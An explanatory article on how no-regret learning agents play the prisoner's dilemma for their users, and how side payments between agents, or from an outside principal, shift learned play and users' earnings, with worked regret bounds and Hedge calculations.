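# Side payments between learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma

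## What is the prisoner's dilemma when learning programs play it for their users?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns more than cooperating, yet when both defect, each earns less than if both had cooperated. The game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to reach the outcome that theory predicts. Computer scientists now study a similar setup in which people have learning programs play for them. The programs play thousands of times, shift towards whatever has earned more, and end up defecting. A side payment is money that one program gives the other, at its own user's expense, depending on what the two programs have just done. Such payments change what the programs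 learn, and a user who cares only about their own earnings can earn more by making them.

The game is named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts each of two arrested robbers to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a more everyday version. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, and each would prefer the other's color. Each must decide whether to keep the cap or give it to the other. Suppose that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each has 2. If both keep their caps, each has 1. If Bill keeps his and Rose gives hers away, Bill has both caps, worth 3, and Rose has nothing. Bill is therefore better off keeping his cap whatever Rose does (3 instead of 2 if she gives hers away, 1 instead of 0 if she keeps it). The same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps.

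Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation. Two cooperators each get R, the reward, and two defectors each get P, the punishment. A player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the sucker's payoff. In the cap game, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

An action is dominant if it gives a higher payoff than every alternative, whatever the other player does. Defection is dominant here because T exceeds R and P exceeds S. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one for each player, where neither player can gain by changing only its own action. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the dilemma. Dominance is the stronger property, since Bill can tell that defecting is best without guessing what Rose will do or knowing what the caps are worth to her.

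The two players' payoffs don't have to match. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, a paper they revised in February 2026, introduce their subject with this matrix, where C means cooperate, D means defect, and the first number in each cell is player 1's:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
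| Player 1 plays D | 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

(D, C) is the outcome in which player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates, and the other three outcomes are written the same way. R, P and S are the same for both players, but T is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. *Paying to Do Better* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024), the first version of the same paper, called the example "somewhat nonstandard" for this reason.

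The asymmetry matters for welfare, the sum of the two players' payoffs. Welfare is 2/3 at (D, D), 1 at (C, D), 4/3 at (C, C) and 2 at (D, C), so mutual cooperation, the outcome one would normally hope for in a prisoner's dilemma, does not produce the most. Mutual cooperation does produce the most in the cap game, where a swap creates 4 in total and a one-sided gift only 3. Some writers make this part of the definition of a symmetric dilemma by also requiring that R be at least (T + S)/2.

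Without money, the extra welfare at (D, C) is no use to player 2, who earns 0 there and would rather have the 1/3 from mutual defection. No lottery over the four outcomes gives both players more than the 2/3 they get from mutual cooperation. If money can change hands, the players could in principle split the total of 2 at (D, C) evenly and have 1 each. This requires the payoffs to be amounts in the same currency as the payments. In many discussions of the dilemma, the payoffs are only rankings, which can't meaningfully be added.

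### Users and agents

The agents are the learning programs, which choose C or D each round. The users are the people or firms who own the agents and keep what they earn, and a user decides only how to set up its agent. Advertisers already work this way. According to Google's *About Smart Bidding*, an advertiser picks a goal, such as a target return on its spending, and learning software bids in every auction. More than 80% of Google's advertisers were using automated bidding in spring 2021, according to its *Setting Smarter Search Bids*. Airlines, hotels and retailers have long let algorithms set prices, and *AI and collusion* (2026), from the CMA, the UK competition authority, describes these algorithms as markedly more common and more sophisticated than they were.

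The two-level picture comes from Kolumbus and Nisan (2021). *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* describes how the agents' repeated play creates a second game between the users, whose moves are the settings they enter and whose payoffs are their agents' average results. A good move in the users' game can look like a mistake in the agents' game. In one example, two firms let agents decide how much to produce. A firm with a true unit cost of 1/2 does better by telling its agent that the cost is 3/8. The agent then overproduces, which by itself would lose the firm money, but the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the firm's profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32.

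The firm gains because it can foresee how the rival's agent will adapt, which its own agent can't do. Kolumbus and Nisan say that such agents lack a "theory of mind". People who play a game repeatedly can sustain cooperation by rewarding each other for cooperating and punishing each other for defecting. The learning agents in this literature don't do this. Each one adjusts to the record of past play, and any foresight has to come from the user.

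### Regret

What "adjusts to the record" means depends on a quantity called regret, or external regret in full. Take the moves that the other agent actually made. Work out what each single action would have earned against them if the agent had used it every time. Regret is the best of these totals minus what the agent did earn. If the agent played a₁, a₂, … and the other side played b₁, b₂, …, and u(a, b) is the payoff from playing a against b, then

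Regret = max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where both sums run over all the rounds so far.

Here are five rounds of the example matrix, from the side of player 1's agent:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 earned | D would have earned | C would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | D | C | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | C | D | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | D | D | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
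| 5 | D | C | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Total | | | 5 | 6 2/3 | 2 |

The best fixed action was D, which would have earned 6 2/3. The agent earned 5, so its regret is 1 2/3, or 1/3 per round. All of the regret comes from rounds 1 and 3, when the agent cooperated.

A no-regret agent is one whose average regret per round goes to zero over time, whatever the other side plays. Its total regret may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the total grows like the square root of the number of rounds, a total of 10 after a hundred rounds becomes 1,000 after a million, and the average falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Several standard algorithms have this property. One of them, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for each action, raises the weights of actions that did well (or would have done well) in the latest round, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights.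 For the dilemma, Kolumbus and colleagues assume only that the agents have the no-regret property, not that they use a particular algorithm.

Regret is calculated from the other side's actual moves, as if they would have been the same had the agent behaved differently. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever, and with the example matrix player 1 earns 2/3 a round. Constant defection against the same record of cooperation would earn 2 a round, so player 1's regret grows by 4/3 every round. In reality, a switch to constant defection would earn 2 once and 1/3 in every later round, because the opponent would start defecting too. Regret doesn't account for this retaliation,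 so a program that meets the no-regret standard does about as well as its best fixed action against the moves it happened to face, but may not play repeated games well in other senses.

If every agent in a game has low regret, their joint record is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a long-run pattern of joint play, described by how often each combination of actions occurs, in which no player would have done better by committing in advance to one fixed action. Drivers who obey a traffic light are an example. Each road goes half the time while the other waits, and a driver who resolved always to go, or always to wait, would do worse. The light makes the drivers' actions depend on each other, which a Nash equilibrium does not allow because each player chooses independently. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true, and as *Multiplicative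 Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) notes, low regret does not in general bring the players' average behaviour close to a Nash equilibrium.

The frequency of each combination of choices, measured over the whole record of play, settles down. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) stresses that the choices in each round may never do so, because agents can cycle through the same few combinations forever.

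Suppose two agents played (C, C) in half their rounds and (D, D) in the other half. Player 1 would average 1/2, but could average 7/6 by always defecting against an opponent who cooperates half the time. So this pattern is not a coarse correlated equilibrium, and two no-regret agents cannot keep it up.

### The payment game

Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos add money to this setting. Play has two phases.

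In the first phase, each user fixes a payment policy, which sets how much their agent pays the other agent after each possible outcome of a round. The dilemma has four outcomes, so a policy is four numbers, each between 0 and a cap M that is assumed to be large compared with the payoffs. Payments can't be negative, so a user can reward the other agent for an outcome but can't fine it.

In the second phase the agents play the dilemma for a large number of rounds. After each round they make the payments that the policies prescribe, and each agent learns from its payoff in the game plus what it received minus what it paid. For agent 1, with s standing for the outcome of the round, that is

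v₁(s) = u₁(s) + p₂₁(s) − p₁₂(s),

where p₂₁ is the payment from agent 2 to agent 1 and p₁₂ the payment in the other direction. Suppose that user 1's policy is to pay 1/4 after (D, C) and nothing otherwise, and that user 2 never pays. A round at (D, C) then gives agent 1 a net 7/4 instead of 2, and agent 2 gets 1/4 instead of 0. Welfare is still 2, since a payment only moves money from one side to the other.

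A user's payoff is the long-run average of these net amounts. Each agent in the payment game learns from its true net earnings, unlike in the earlier model, where the firm gave its agent a false cost. The user bears the full cost of whatever its agent pays out.

In the payment game, the users' moves are their policies and their payoffs are long-run averages. Kolumbus and colleagues analyse it as a one-shot game with full information, in which the users choose their policies once, knowing the underlying payoffs. They assume that a user who would earn the same in the long run with or without a payment does not make it.

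The results depend heavily on these assumptions. Policies have to stay fixed long enough for the agents to reach low regret, so the results don't cover a user who revises its offer every few rounds. That limit seems tolerable where rounds are very short, as in advertising, where Kolumbus and colleagues mention thousands or millions of auctions an hour. Payoffs are averaged over an endless run, so however much a user spends while the agents are still learning doesn't affect the average. A user can't announce a payment and then withhold it. Users also choose policies but not algorithms, so they can't replace their agents with tit-for-tat players. Kolumbus and colleagues examine which policies would be an equilibrium of the payment game, but not how users would reach one.

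Kolumbus and colleagues call a game "stable" for a given set of agents if paying nothing is an equilibrium of the payment game once the number of rounds is large enough, meaning that no user can gain by starting to pay when the other users don't. They call a game simply "stable" if this holds for every set of no-regret agents. The word describes the users' incentives, not whether the agents' play settles down. Two agents could settle into defecting in almost every round, and the game would still be unstable if one of their users could gain by paying. Checking whether a game is stable therefore requires knowing what the agents learn to play when nobody pays, because that determines the income a paying user has to beat.

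## Why do learning agents end up defecting when nobody pays?

Each time a no-regret agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, its total regret goes up, and nothing it does later can lower it. Its average regret must go to zero, so the share of rounds in which it cooperates must go to zero too.

To see this, compare the agent's record with constant defection. In a round where the agent defected, D would have earned the same, so the round adds no regret. In a round where it cooperated, D would have earned T − R more if the other agent cooperated, and P − S more if the other agent defected. Both differences are positive because D is dominant. For the same reason, D is always the best fixed action in hindsight. So

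Regret = (T − R) × (rounds in which both cooperated) + (P − S) × (rounds in which only this agent cooperated).

Let d be the smaller of T − R and P − S. Every cooperative round costs at least d, which gives

share of cooperative rounds ≤ (average regret per round) / d.

Since d is fixed, the right-hand side goes to zero for any no-regret agent, whatever its algorithm and whatever the other agent does. If both agents are no-regret, the share of rounds at (D, D) goes to one and each user's average earnings go to P.

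### Hedge, update by update

How fast agents learn to defect depends on the algorithm. Hedge, a standard version of multiplicative weights, is easiest to explain using player 2's agent in the example matrix. Player 2's T, R, P and S are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so T − R and P − S are both 1/3. This agent therefore gets exactly 1/3 less per round from cooperating than from defecting, whatever agent 1 does.

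The agent starts with a weight of 1 on each action. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by exp(ηu), where u is what that action earned, or would have earned, in that round. η (eta) sets how fast the agent learns. For a run of 10,000 rounds, a good choice is about 0.0235, as explained below.

In round 1 the agent cooperates with probability 1/2. Suppose agent 1 cooperates. Defecting would have earned the agent 1 and cooperating 2/3, so the weight on defecting becomes 1.0238 and the weight on cooperating 1.0158, and the probability of cooperating in round 2 is 49.8%. If agent 1 then defects, defecting would have earned 1/3 and cooperating nothing, and the probability falls to 49.6%. Defecting earns 1/3 more whatever agent 1 does, so after t rounds the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + exp(ηt/3)), where η is the learning rate. That is 31% after 100 rounds, 2% after 500 and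 0.04% after 1,000. Adding up these probabilities gives about 89 cooperative rounds out of 10,000, nearly all of them early on.

Hedge also has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of payoffs between 0 and 1. The two weights add up to 2 at the start. After n rounds their total is at least the weight of D alone, which is exp(ηG_D), where G_D is what constant defection would have earned. In each round the total grows by a factor of at most exp(ηg + η²/8), where g is the agent's expected payoff in that round. (This step is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities.) Multiplying over all the rounds, and writing G for the agent's total expected payoff,

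exp(ηG_D) ≤ 2 exp(ηG + η²n/8),

and taking logarithms,

G_D − G ≤ (ln 2)/η + ηn/8.

A larger η shrinks the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln 2 / n), where it equals √(n ln 2 / 2). For 10,000 rounds that is about 59. Agent 2 gives up 1/3 each time it cooperates, so it can cooperate in at most about 177 rounds on average, or 1.8%. The actual figure, 89, is half that, because the guarantee also has to cover payoff sequences much harder to learn from than a dilemma. Over a million rounds, with η reset to match, the limit rises to about 1,766 rounds but falls as a share of the total, to 0.18%.

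Agent 1's payoffs range from 0 to 2, which doubles the regret bound, and its smaller payoff gap between defecting and cooperating is also 1/3. It can therefore cooperate in at most about 353 of the 10,000 rounds.

The bound is weak when d is small. If defecting earns only 0.01 more than cooperating, the bound allows up to 5,887 cooperative rounds out of 10,000. Agents in such a game still end up defecting, but this may take millions of rounds.

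Hedge also requires the payoff that the unplayed action would have earned. An agent that sees only its own payoff can use EXP3, a related algorithm that estimates the missing payoff and learns more slowly. Kolumbus and colleagues count EXP3 among the standard no-regret algorithms, so the long-run outcome is the same.

### Games solved by successive dominance

Both agents in the prisoner's dilemma have a dominant action. Kolumbus and colleagues prove a more general result (Proposition A.1) that requires only one agent to have a dominant action at the outset. A second agent must then have a single best action once the first plays its dominant one, a third must have a single best action given the actions of the first two, and so on. In any such game, the long-run frequencies with which no-regret agents play their actions converge to the unique Nash equilibrium.

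The proof uses coarse correlated equilibria, the long-run patterns of play that no-regret agents can sustain. In any such pattern, the first agent must always play its dominant action, since otherwise it would have positive regret. The second agent must then always play its best response to that action for the same reason. Repeating the argument for each remaining agent leaves only one possible pattern.

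Suppose a department store earns more by opening on Sundays, whatever the café next door does. The café earns 2 if it opens when the store is open, loses 1 if it opens when the store is closed, and gets 0 if it stays shut. The café has no dominant action. But compared with always opening, it loses 2 each time it stays shut while the store is open, and saves at most 1 each time the store is closed. The number of Sundays it stays shut while the store is open is therefore at most half the sum of its regret and the number of Sundays the store is closed. Both become negligible relative to the total number of Sundays, so the café's agent also learns to open almost every Sunday, though later than the store's. Analyzing agents that pay each other requires this wider result, because a payment can remove one agent's dominant action.

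### Why the agents don't learn tit-for-tat

Since regret doesn't account for retaliation, a no-regret agent learns to defect even when the other side plays tit-for-tat. Suppose agent 1 plays tit-for-tat and agent 2 runs Hedge with the settings above. By the regret calculation, cooperating still earns agent 2 1/3 less per round than defecting, so it moves towards defection on the same schedule as before. Agent 1 copies it, and agent 2 ends up earning about 1/3 a round, when constant cooperation would have earned it 2/3. Its expected regret never exceeds 59, so it does well by that standard.

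Policy regret, as *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines it, instead compares the agent with the best fixed policy, given the responses that this policy would have drawn from the other side. The Hedge agent's policy regret against tit-for-tat is about 1/3 a round. An agent that always cooperated would have no policy regret, but its ordinary regret would be 1/3 a round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that against some opponents with short memories, every sequence of moves that keeps one kind of regret low makes the other grow in proportion to the number of rounds. With player 2's payoffs, tit-for-tat is such an opponent.

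Liu and colleagues define a version of regret for repeated games that also compares the agent with strategies that react to the other side. In their dilemma, where T is 1 and R is 0.6, two tit-for-tat players have a regret of at most 0.4 over the whole game, because a player can gain only by defecting in the last round. This measure favors reciprocity, but low regret is hard to achieve. Liu and colleagues construct an opponent that commits early to cooperating or defecting forever, depending on the agent's first move. An agent that guesses wrong cannot correct the mistake, so no algorithm can guarantee low regret against every opponent of this kind. Their own algorithms need further conditions, including that old rounds gradually stop affecting the other side's strategy.

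Whether tit-for-tat sustains cooperation also depends on the payoffs. In the example matrix, player 1 could alternate between D and C against a tit-for-tat opponent and average 1 per round, more than the 2/3 from steady cooperation.

When both agents run Hedge, neither retaliates as tit-for-tat does. In the example, agent 2 drifts towards defection at the same rate whatever agent 1 plays, so agent 1 would gain nothing by cooperating in the hope that agent 2 will follow. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* shows more generally that if both players use no-regret algorithms that are "stable" (roughly, no single past round has much effect on their choices), neither has policy regret in expectation. I think this is the best reply to the complaint that no-regret agents are too simple to see the benefits of reciprocity. The complaint is fair when the opponent plays tit-for-tat, but there is little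 reciprocity to miss when two such agents play each other.

### Learners that cooperate without payments

Some common learning programs are not no-regret in this sense, and several of them learn to cooperate without being paid. Two agents that settle at (C, C) each have regret of T − R per round, so the bound doesn't apply to them.

The simplest cases are bandit algorithms, which keep an average payoff for each action and have no idea that another player exists. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, which they revised in February 2026, found that the outcome depends on how much randomness the algorithms use:

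| How both agents explore | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|
| Random moves at a constant rate (epsilon-greedy) | Always defection |
| Random moves that die out over time | Sometimes cooperation |
| No randomness, identical algorithms | Always cooperation |

Two identical programs with no randomness make the same move every round, so only (C, C) and (D, D) ever occur. Each program records R as the payoff from cooperating and the lower P as the payoff from defecting, so it comes to favor cooperating without ever observing the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. Cooperation can survive even when the programs' moves don't always match. When Douglas and colleagues gave two such programs different exploration settings, 41.3% of 73,000 simulated games still ended in cooperation. The programs' low-regret guarantee holds only if the distribution of payoffs stays the same over time, which it doesn't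 when the other player is learning too.

Douglas and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for random exploration that dies out slowly. With T set to 1 and S to 0, cooperation is likely if P is less than a quarter of R. In the example, Player 2's P is half of R, so a symmetric game with those payoffs would probably end in defection.

A Q-learner estimates the value of each action as its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what follows, and updates only the estimate for the action it played. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learners that can't condition on past moves. They proved that with persistent but rare exploration, only defection survives in the long run, but the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the agents put more weight on the future (a higher discount factor). This takes so long because exploration keeps pushing the estimated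 value of defecting above what mutual defection can yield. When both agents defect, the estimates fall and both go back to cooperating. A simulation can therefore show cooperation for a very long time even though theory predicts eventual defection.

Q-learners that remember one round can learn to cooperate permanently. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023; published 2025) proves this for two players that share a single table of estimates. The players start by always defecting, but they overestimate what cooperation would bring. Repeated mutual defection lowers their estimate for defecting until it falls below the one for cooperating, and both switch at the same time. They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection for a while, then settle on a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates after both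 players made the same move and defects otherwise.

The proof requires small learning steps, little exploration and a discount factor above (T − R)/(R − P). In experiments with 100 runs of 2,000 rounds per setting, no run reached cooperation when the exploration rate was 0.2. The payoffs in the example can't meet the discount factor condition, because the ratio for player 2 is 1 and discount factors are below 1. By defecting against a Pavlov partner, player 2 gains 1/3 now and loses 1/3 in the next round, so defecting is worthwhile with any discounting.

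The shared table is a strong assumption, but separate Q-learners can cooperate too. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two Q-learners in a dilemma with payoffs T, R, P and S of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2. Cooperation was high when the agents learned slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight. Other combinations led to low cooperation or full defection.

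Agents can also come to cooperate by learning how the other side adapts. Earlier methods built a model of the other agent's learning rule into the program. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got the same effect by training agents against varied opponents. The agents were neural networks that could use the whole history of a 100-round game, with T, R, P and S at 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed opponents with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Across 10 random seeds, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

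The agents defected when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents or gave the agents information about whom they were facing. The explanation seems to be that an agent facing unknown opponents has to work out during a game how to respond to them, which lets an opponent steer it. When Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a second against it, the second learned extortion, getting the first to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the gains. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating. This last step was less reliable with one of the two training methods, where some pairs fell back into defection depending on the random seed.

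So no-regret agents provably learn to defect, but learning programs in general may or may not. How well the no-regret assumption fits deployed software varies by market. Kolumbus and colleagues cite two studies of large auction datasets in which bidders' behavior was broadly consistent with no-regret learning. The assumption seems to fit retail pricing less well. Bertrand and colleagues cite evidence that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised profit margins only when several competitors used them. In the example matrix, a user gains from paying only if it leaves them with more than 1/3 a round when the agents are no-regret learners, or more than 2/3 when the agents already cooperate.

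## How does a payment change what the agents learn?

In the example, agent 2 learns to defect because defecting earns it 1/3 more than cooperating, whatever agent 1 does. If agent 1 pays agent 2 a little more than 1/3 each time agent 2 cooperates, cooperating earns agent 2 more than defecting, so it learns to cooperate.

Kolumbus and colleagues set the payment at 1/3 + ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small positive margin. Agent 1 pays this amount in every round in which agent 2 cooperates, whatever agent 1 itself did, and player 2 pays nothing. The payment changes only the column in which player 2 cooperates:

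| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 1/3 − ε, 1 + ε | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 plays D | 5/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε | 1/3, 1/3 |

If agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 gets 1 + ε from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If agent 1 defects, agent 2 gets 1/3 + ε from cooperating and 1/3 from defecting. Cooperating is better by ε either way, so C is now dominant for agent 2. D is still dominant for agent 1, which gets 4/3 more by defecting against a cooperator and 1/3 more by defecting against a defector. The payment doesn't change these differences, because it depends only on agent 2's action.

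Each defection now adds ε to player 2's regret, so the share of rounds in which it defects must go to zero, and play settles on (D, C). Player 1's earnings rise from 1/3 a round to 5/3 − ε, and player 2's rise from 1/3 to 1/3 + ε. Total welfare triples from 2/3 to 2, and player 1 gets almost all of the increase. A no-regret agent can't keep refusing the offer to hold out for a larger share, as a person might, because each refusal adds another ε to its regret.

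Agent 1 could also pay only at (D, C), and not when both agents cooperate. Agent 2 would then have no dominant action, since it would still earn 1/3 more by defecting when agent 1 cooperates. But agent 1 would learn to defect anyway, and agent 2 does better by cooperating when agent 1 defects. Play therefore still settles on (D, C), by the result on successive dominance, with the same long-run payoffs. This policy saves agent 1 some money early on, but agent 2 takes longer to start learning to cooperate.

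Under either policy, player 1 has to keep paying because (D, C) is not an equilibrium of the dilemma. If the payments stopped, agent 2 would again earn 1/3 more by defecting, and would eventually defect again. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023), by contrast, a mediator pays learners to move them to an equilibrium of the original game. Its average payment can shrink to zero because no learner gains by leaving an equilibrium.

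### When player 2 pays

Now suppose that player 2 is the payer, and that its agent pays 1/3 + ε whenever agent 1 cooperates:

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays C | 1 + ε, 1/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε, 2/3 − ε |
| Player 1 plays D | 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

D is still dominant for agent 2, by a margin of 1/3. Agent 1 has no dominant action. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 2 from defecting and only 1 + ε from cooperating. But once agent 2 defects in nearly every round, cooperating earns agent 1 ε more than defecting, so play settles on (C, D).

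When player 2 pays, player 1 gets 1/3 + ε and player 2 gets 2/3 − ε. Both do better than without payments, but welfare is 1, compared with 4/3 at mutual cooperation and 2 when player 1 pays. A payer pushes play towards the outcome that is best for the payer after the payment, which may not have the highest welfare. In both versions, the payer's own agent keeps defecting. Paying is profitable for either user here, though not in every dilemma. Each user would rather be the payer than the payee, which matters once both can pay.

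Agent 1 also learns more slowly in this version. Each time it defects while agent 2 is still cooperating, it gets 1 − ε more than it would have by cooperating. Both agents can then defect for (1 − ε)/ε rounds before constant cooperation would have earned agent 1 as much. That is 9 rounds if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01.

### How large should the margin be?

If only long-run averages count, the payer's losses while the agents are still learning average out to zero, so a smaller positive margin is always better for the payer. For example, a margin of 0.001 is better than 0.01. There is no best margin, however, because a margin of zero leaves agent 2 indifferent, and it may then not cooperate at all.

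Over a limited number of rounds, a small margin can be expensive. With player 1 as the payer, agent 2 loses exactly ε each time it defects, so

number of defections = agent 2's regret / ε.

Hedge's expected regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 59. This bound still holds with the payment if ε is below 1/3, because agent 2's payoffs then run from 1/3 to 1 + ε, a range of less than 1. The bound therefore allows up to about 5,900 defections with a margin of 0.01, more than half of all rounds, and up to about 590 with a margin of 0.1.

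*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* gives an example with the same ratio, in which a player facing a learner with average regret r can obtain a payoff of r/ε. When ε is small, the learner's regret has to become very small before this payoff becomes negligible.

The payer's best margin balances the two costs. Let r be the bound on agent 2's average regret per round, here 0.0059. In the worst case, agent 2 defects in a share r/ε of the rounds. If agent 1 always defects, player 1 gets 1/3 in those rounds and 5/3 − ε in the others, which averages

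5/3 + r − ε − 4r/(3ε).

The term −ε is the loss from a larger margin, and −4r/(3ε) is the loss from slower learning. The average is highest when the two losses are equal, at ε = √(4r/3), or about 0.089. Player 1 then earns at least 1.495 a round, though agent 1's own early cooperation can reduce this by up to another 0.01.

This is a worst-case calculation. Hedge itself defects about half as often as the bound allows, or less, and its actual behavior favors a smaller margin of about 0.063. The table compares the two over 10,000 rounds, again leaving out agent 1's early cooperation:

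| Margin ε | Defections, worst case | Player 1's average, worst case | Defections, Hedge | Player 1's average, Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,887 | 0.88 | 2,559 | 1.32 |
| 0.05 | 1,177 | 1.47 | 589 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 589 | 1.49 | 295 | 1.53 |
| 0.3 | 196 | 1.35 | 98 | 1.36 |

Player 1 loses more by offering too little than by offering too much. Even with a margin of 0.01, it earns well over the 1/3 it would get without paying. Since r falls with the square root of the number of rounds, the best margin falls only with the fourth root, so it shrinks slowly as the run gets longer. Over a million rounds, the worst-case calculation gives a margin of 0.028 and average earnings of at least 1.61, before subtracting losses from agent 1's early mistakes.

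A user who could change the payment partway through would do better still. Against Hedge, player 1 could offer a margin of 0.3 for the first 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after that. By then, agent 2 would be defecting less than 0.1% of the time, and the smaller margin would keep it there. Player 1 would average about 1.62, compared with 1.54 at the best fixed margin. The payment game doesn't allow this because policies are fixed. The no-regret property alone also doesn't guarantee that it works, since another algorithm with the same regret bound could respond to the cut with thousands of defections.

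### Finding the price

So far, player 1 has known that agent 2 loses exactly 1/3 by cooperating, but a firm often won't know what its rival earns. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows how to work out the payoffs of no-regret agents by paying them and watching what they do.

In this setting, the payments come from a principal, an outside party that doesn't play the game. The principal knows which actions each agent has and that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, but nothing else about the payoffs. In each round it chooses how much to pay each agent for each action, then observes what the agents choose. It can learn only the differences between an agent's payoffs, because adding the same amount to the payoff of every action wouldn't change the agent's behavior. Those differences are enough to set a price. For example, the principal could learn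 that agent 2 gets 1/3 more from defecting, but not that it earns 1/3 at mutual defection.

Zhang and colleagues explain that a principal can't find the right price by trying one, seeing whether the agent cooperates, and raising or lowering it accordingly, because past payoffs still influence the agent. Suppose that agent 2 runs Hedge for 1,000 rounds without payments, and defecting builds up a payoff lead of 333 over cooperating. If the principal then offers 1/3 + 0.1, cooperating gains back only 0.1 a round, so the agent needs 3,333 rounds to become as likely to cooperate as to defect. A principal that tested this price for 1,000 rounds would wrongly conclude that it was too low.

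Their method adjusts the payments after every round and uses the average payment over the whole run. With two actions, it works like this:

1. The principal starts by offering 1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.
2. After each round, it lowers the payment for the action that the agent just played and raises the other by the same amount, keeping both between 0 and 2.
3. At the end, it averages the payments for each action. The difference between the averages is its estimate of the price.

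For agent 2, the averages approach 7/6 for cooperating and 5/6 for defecting. The difference of 1/3 exactly cancels the advantage of defecting.

The proof treats the process as a zero-sum game in which the agent tries to maximize its payoff plus payments and the principal tries to minimize that total. It first shifts the agent's payoffs so that they average zero across its two actions. The principal could always have chosen fixed payments that made both actions worth exactly 1. Because the principal adjusts payments with a no-regret algorithm, the agent's average total can't be much above 1. The agent also has low regret, so neither action can have been worth much more than 1 on average. The two actions' average values add up to 2, so neither can be much below 1 either. The average payments must therefore nearly cancel the difference between the two actions' payoffs.

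This works for any no-regret algorithm. The number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so an estimate ten times as precise takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this scaling. An agent whose regret bound allows small mistakes can behave exactly like one with slightly different payoffs, and the principal cannot tell them apart until the average regret is small enough.

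With several agents, the principal studies one at a time and pays each of the others 2 for playing an assigned action. Payoffs differ by at most 1, so the payment makes the assigned action better by at least 1, and the others almost always play it. The principal also sends signals to tell agents which situation they are in. The method requires each agent to have low regret under each signal separately, so that good results under one signal can't offset poor choices under another.

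Signals can also make the trial-and-error approach work. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, assume that an agent keeps a separate learning record for each signal and starts afresh when it receives a new one. Their mediator keeps a range that must contain the right price, and tests two prices, one quarter and three quarters of the way along it, each under a new signal. A test is conclusive if the agent plays the paid action in at least three quarters of the rounds or in at most one quarter. The tests are long enough that an inconclusive result means the tested price is close to the right one. The two prices can't both be that close, so at least one test is conclusive and the range shrinks by at least a sixth. If regret over N rounds is at most √N, the first two tests take 256 rounds each. In games with many actions, the guarantee requires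 far fewer rounds than the one from Zhang and colleagues.

Once the principal has estimated the payoffs, it can pay for the outcome it prefers. Zhang and colleagues' principal pays the estimated price plus an allowance for error and a further margin. Over T rounds, its average value after payments is within order T^(−1/4) of the best it could achieve in the long run with full knowledge. The same fourth root appeared in player 1's choice of margin, where a smaller margin also meant slower learning.

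### When the payer is also a player

Player 1 can't pay its own agent, agent 1, to stick to one action while player 1 learns about agent 2, but in the prisoner's dilemma it may not need to. As long as payments depend only on agent 2's action, D stays dominant for agent 1, so agent 2 soon faces an opponent that almost always defects. Player 1 then needs to learn only how much payoff agent 2 loses by cooperating with a defector, and the single-agent method, which uses no signals, should be enough. In other games, agent 1 might keep changing its action while player 1 learns. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether payments without signals are enough when there are several agents.

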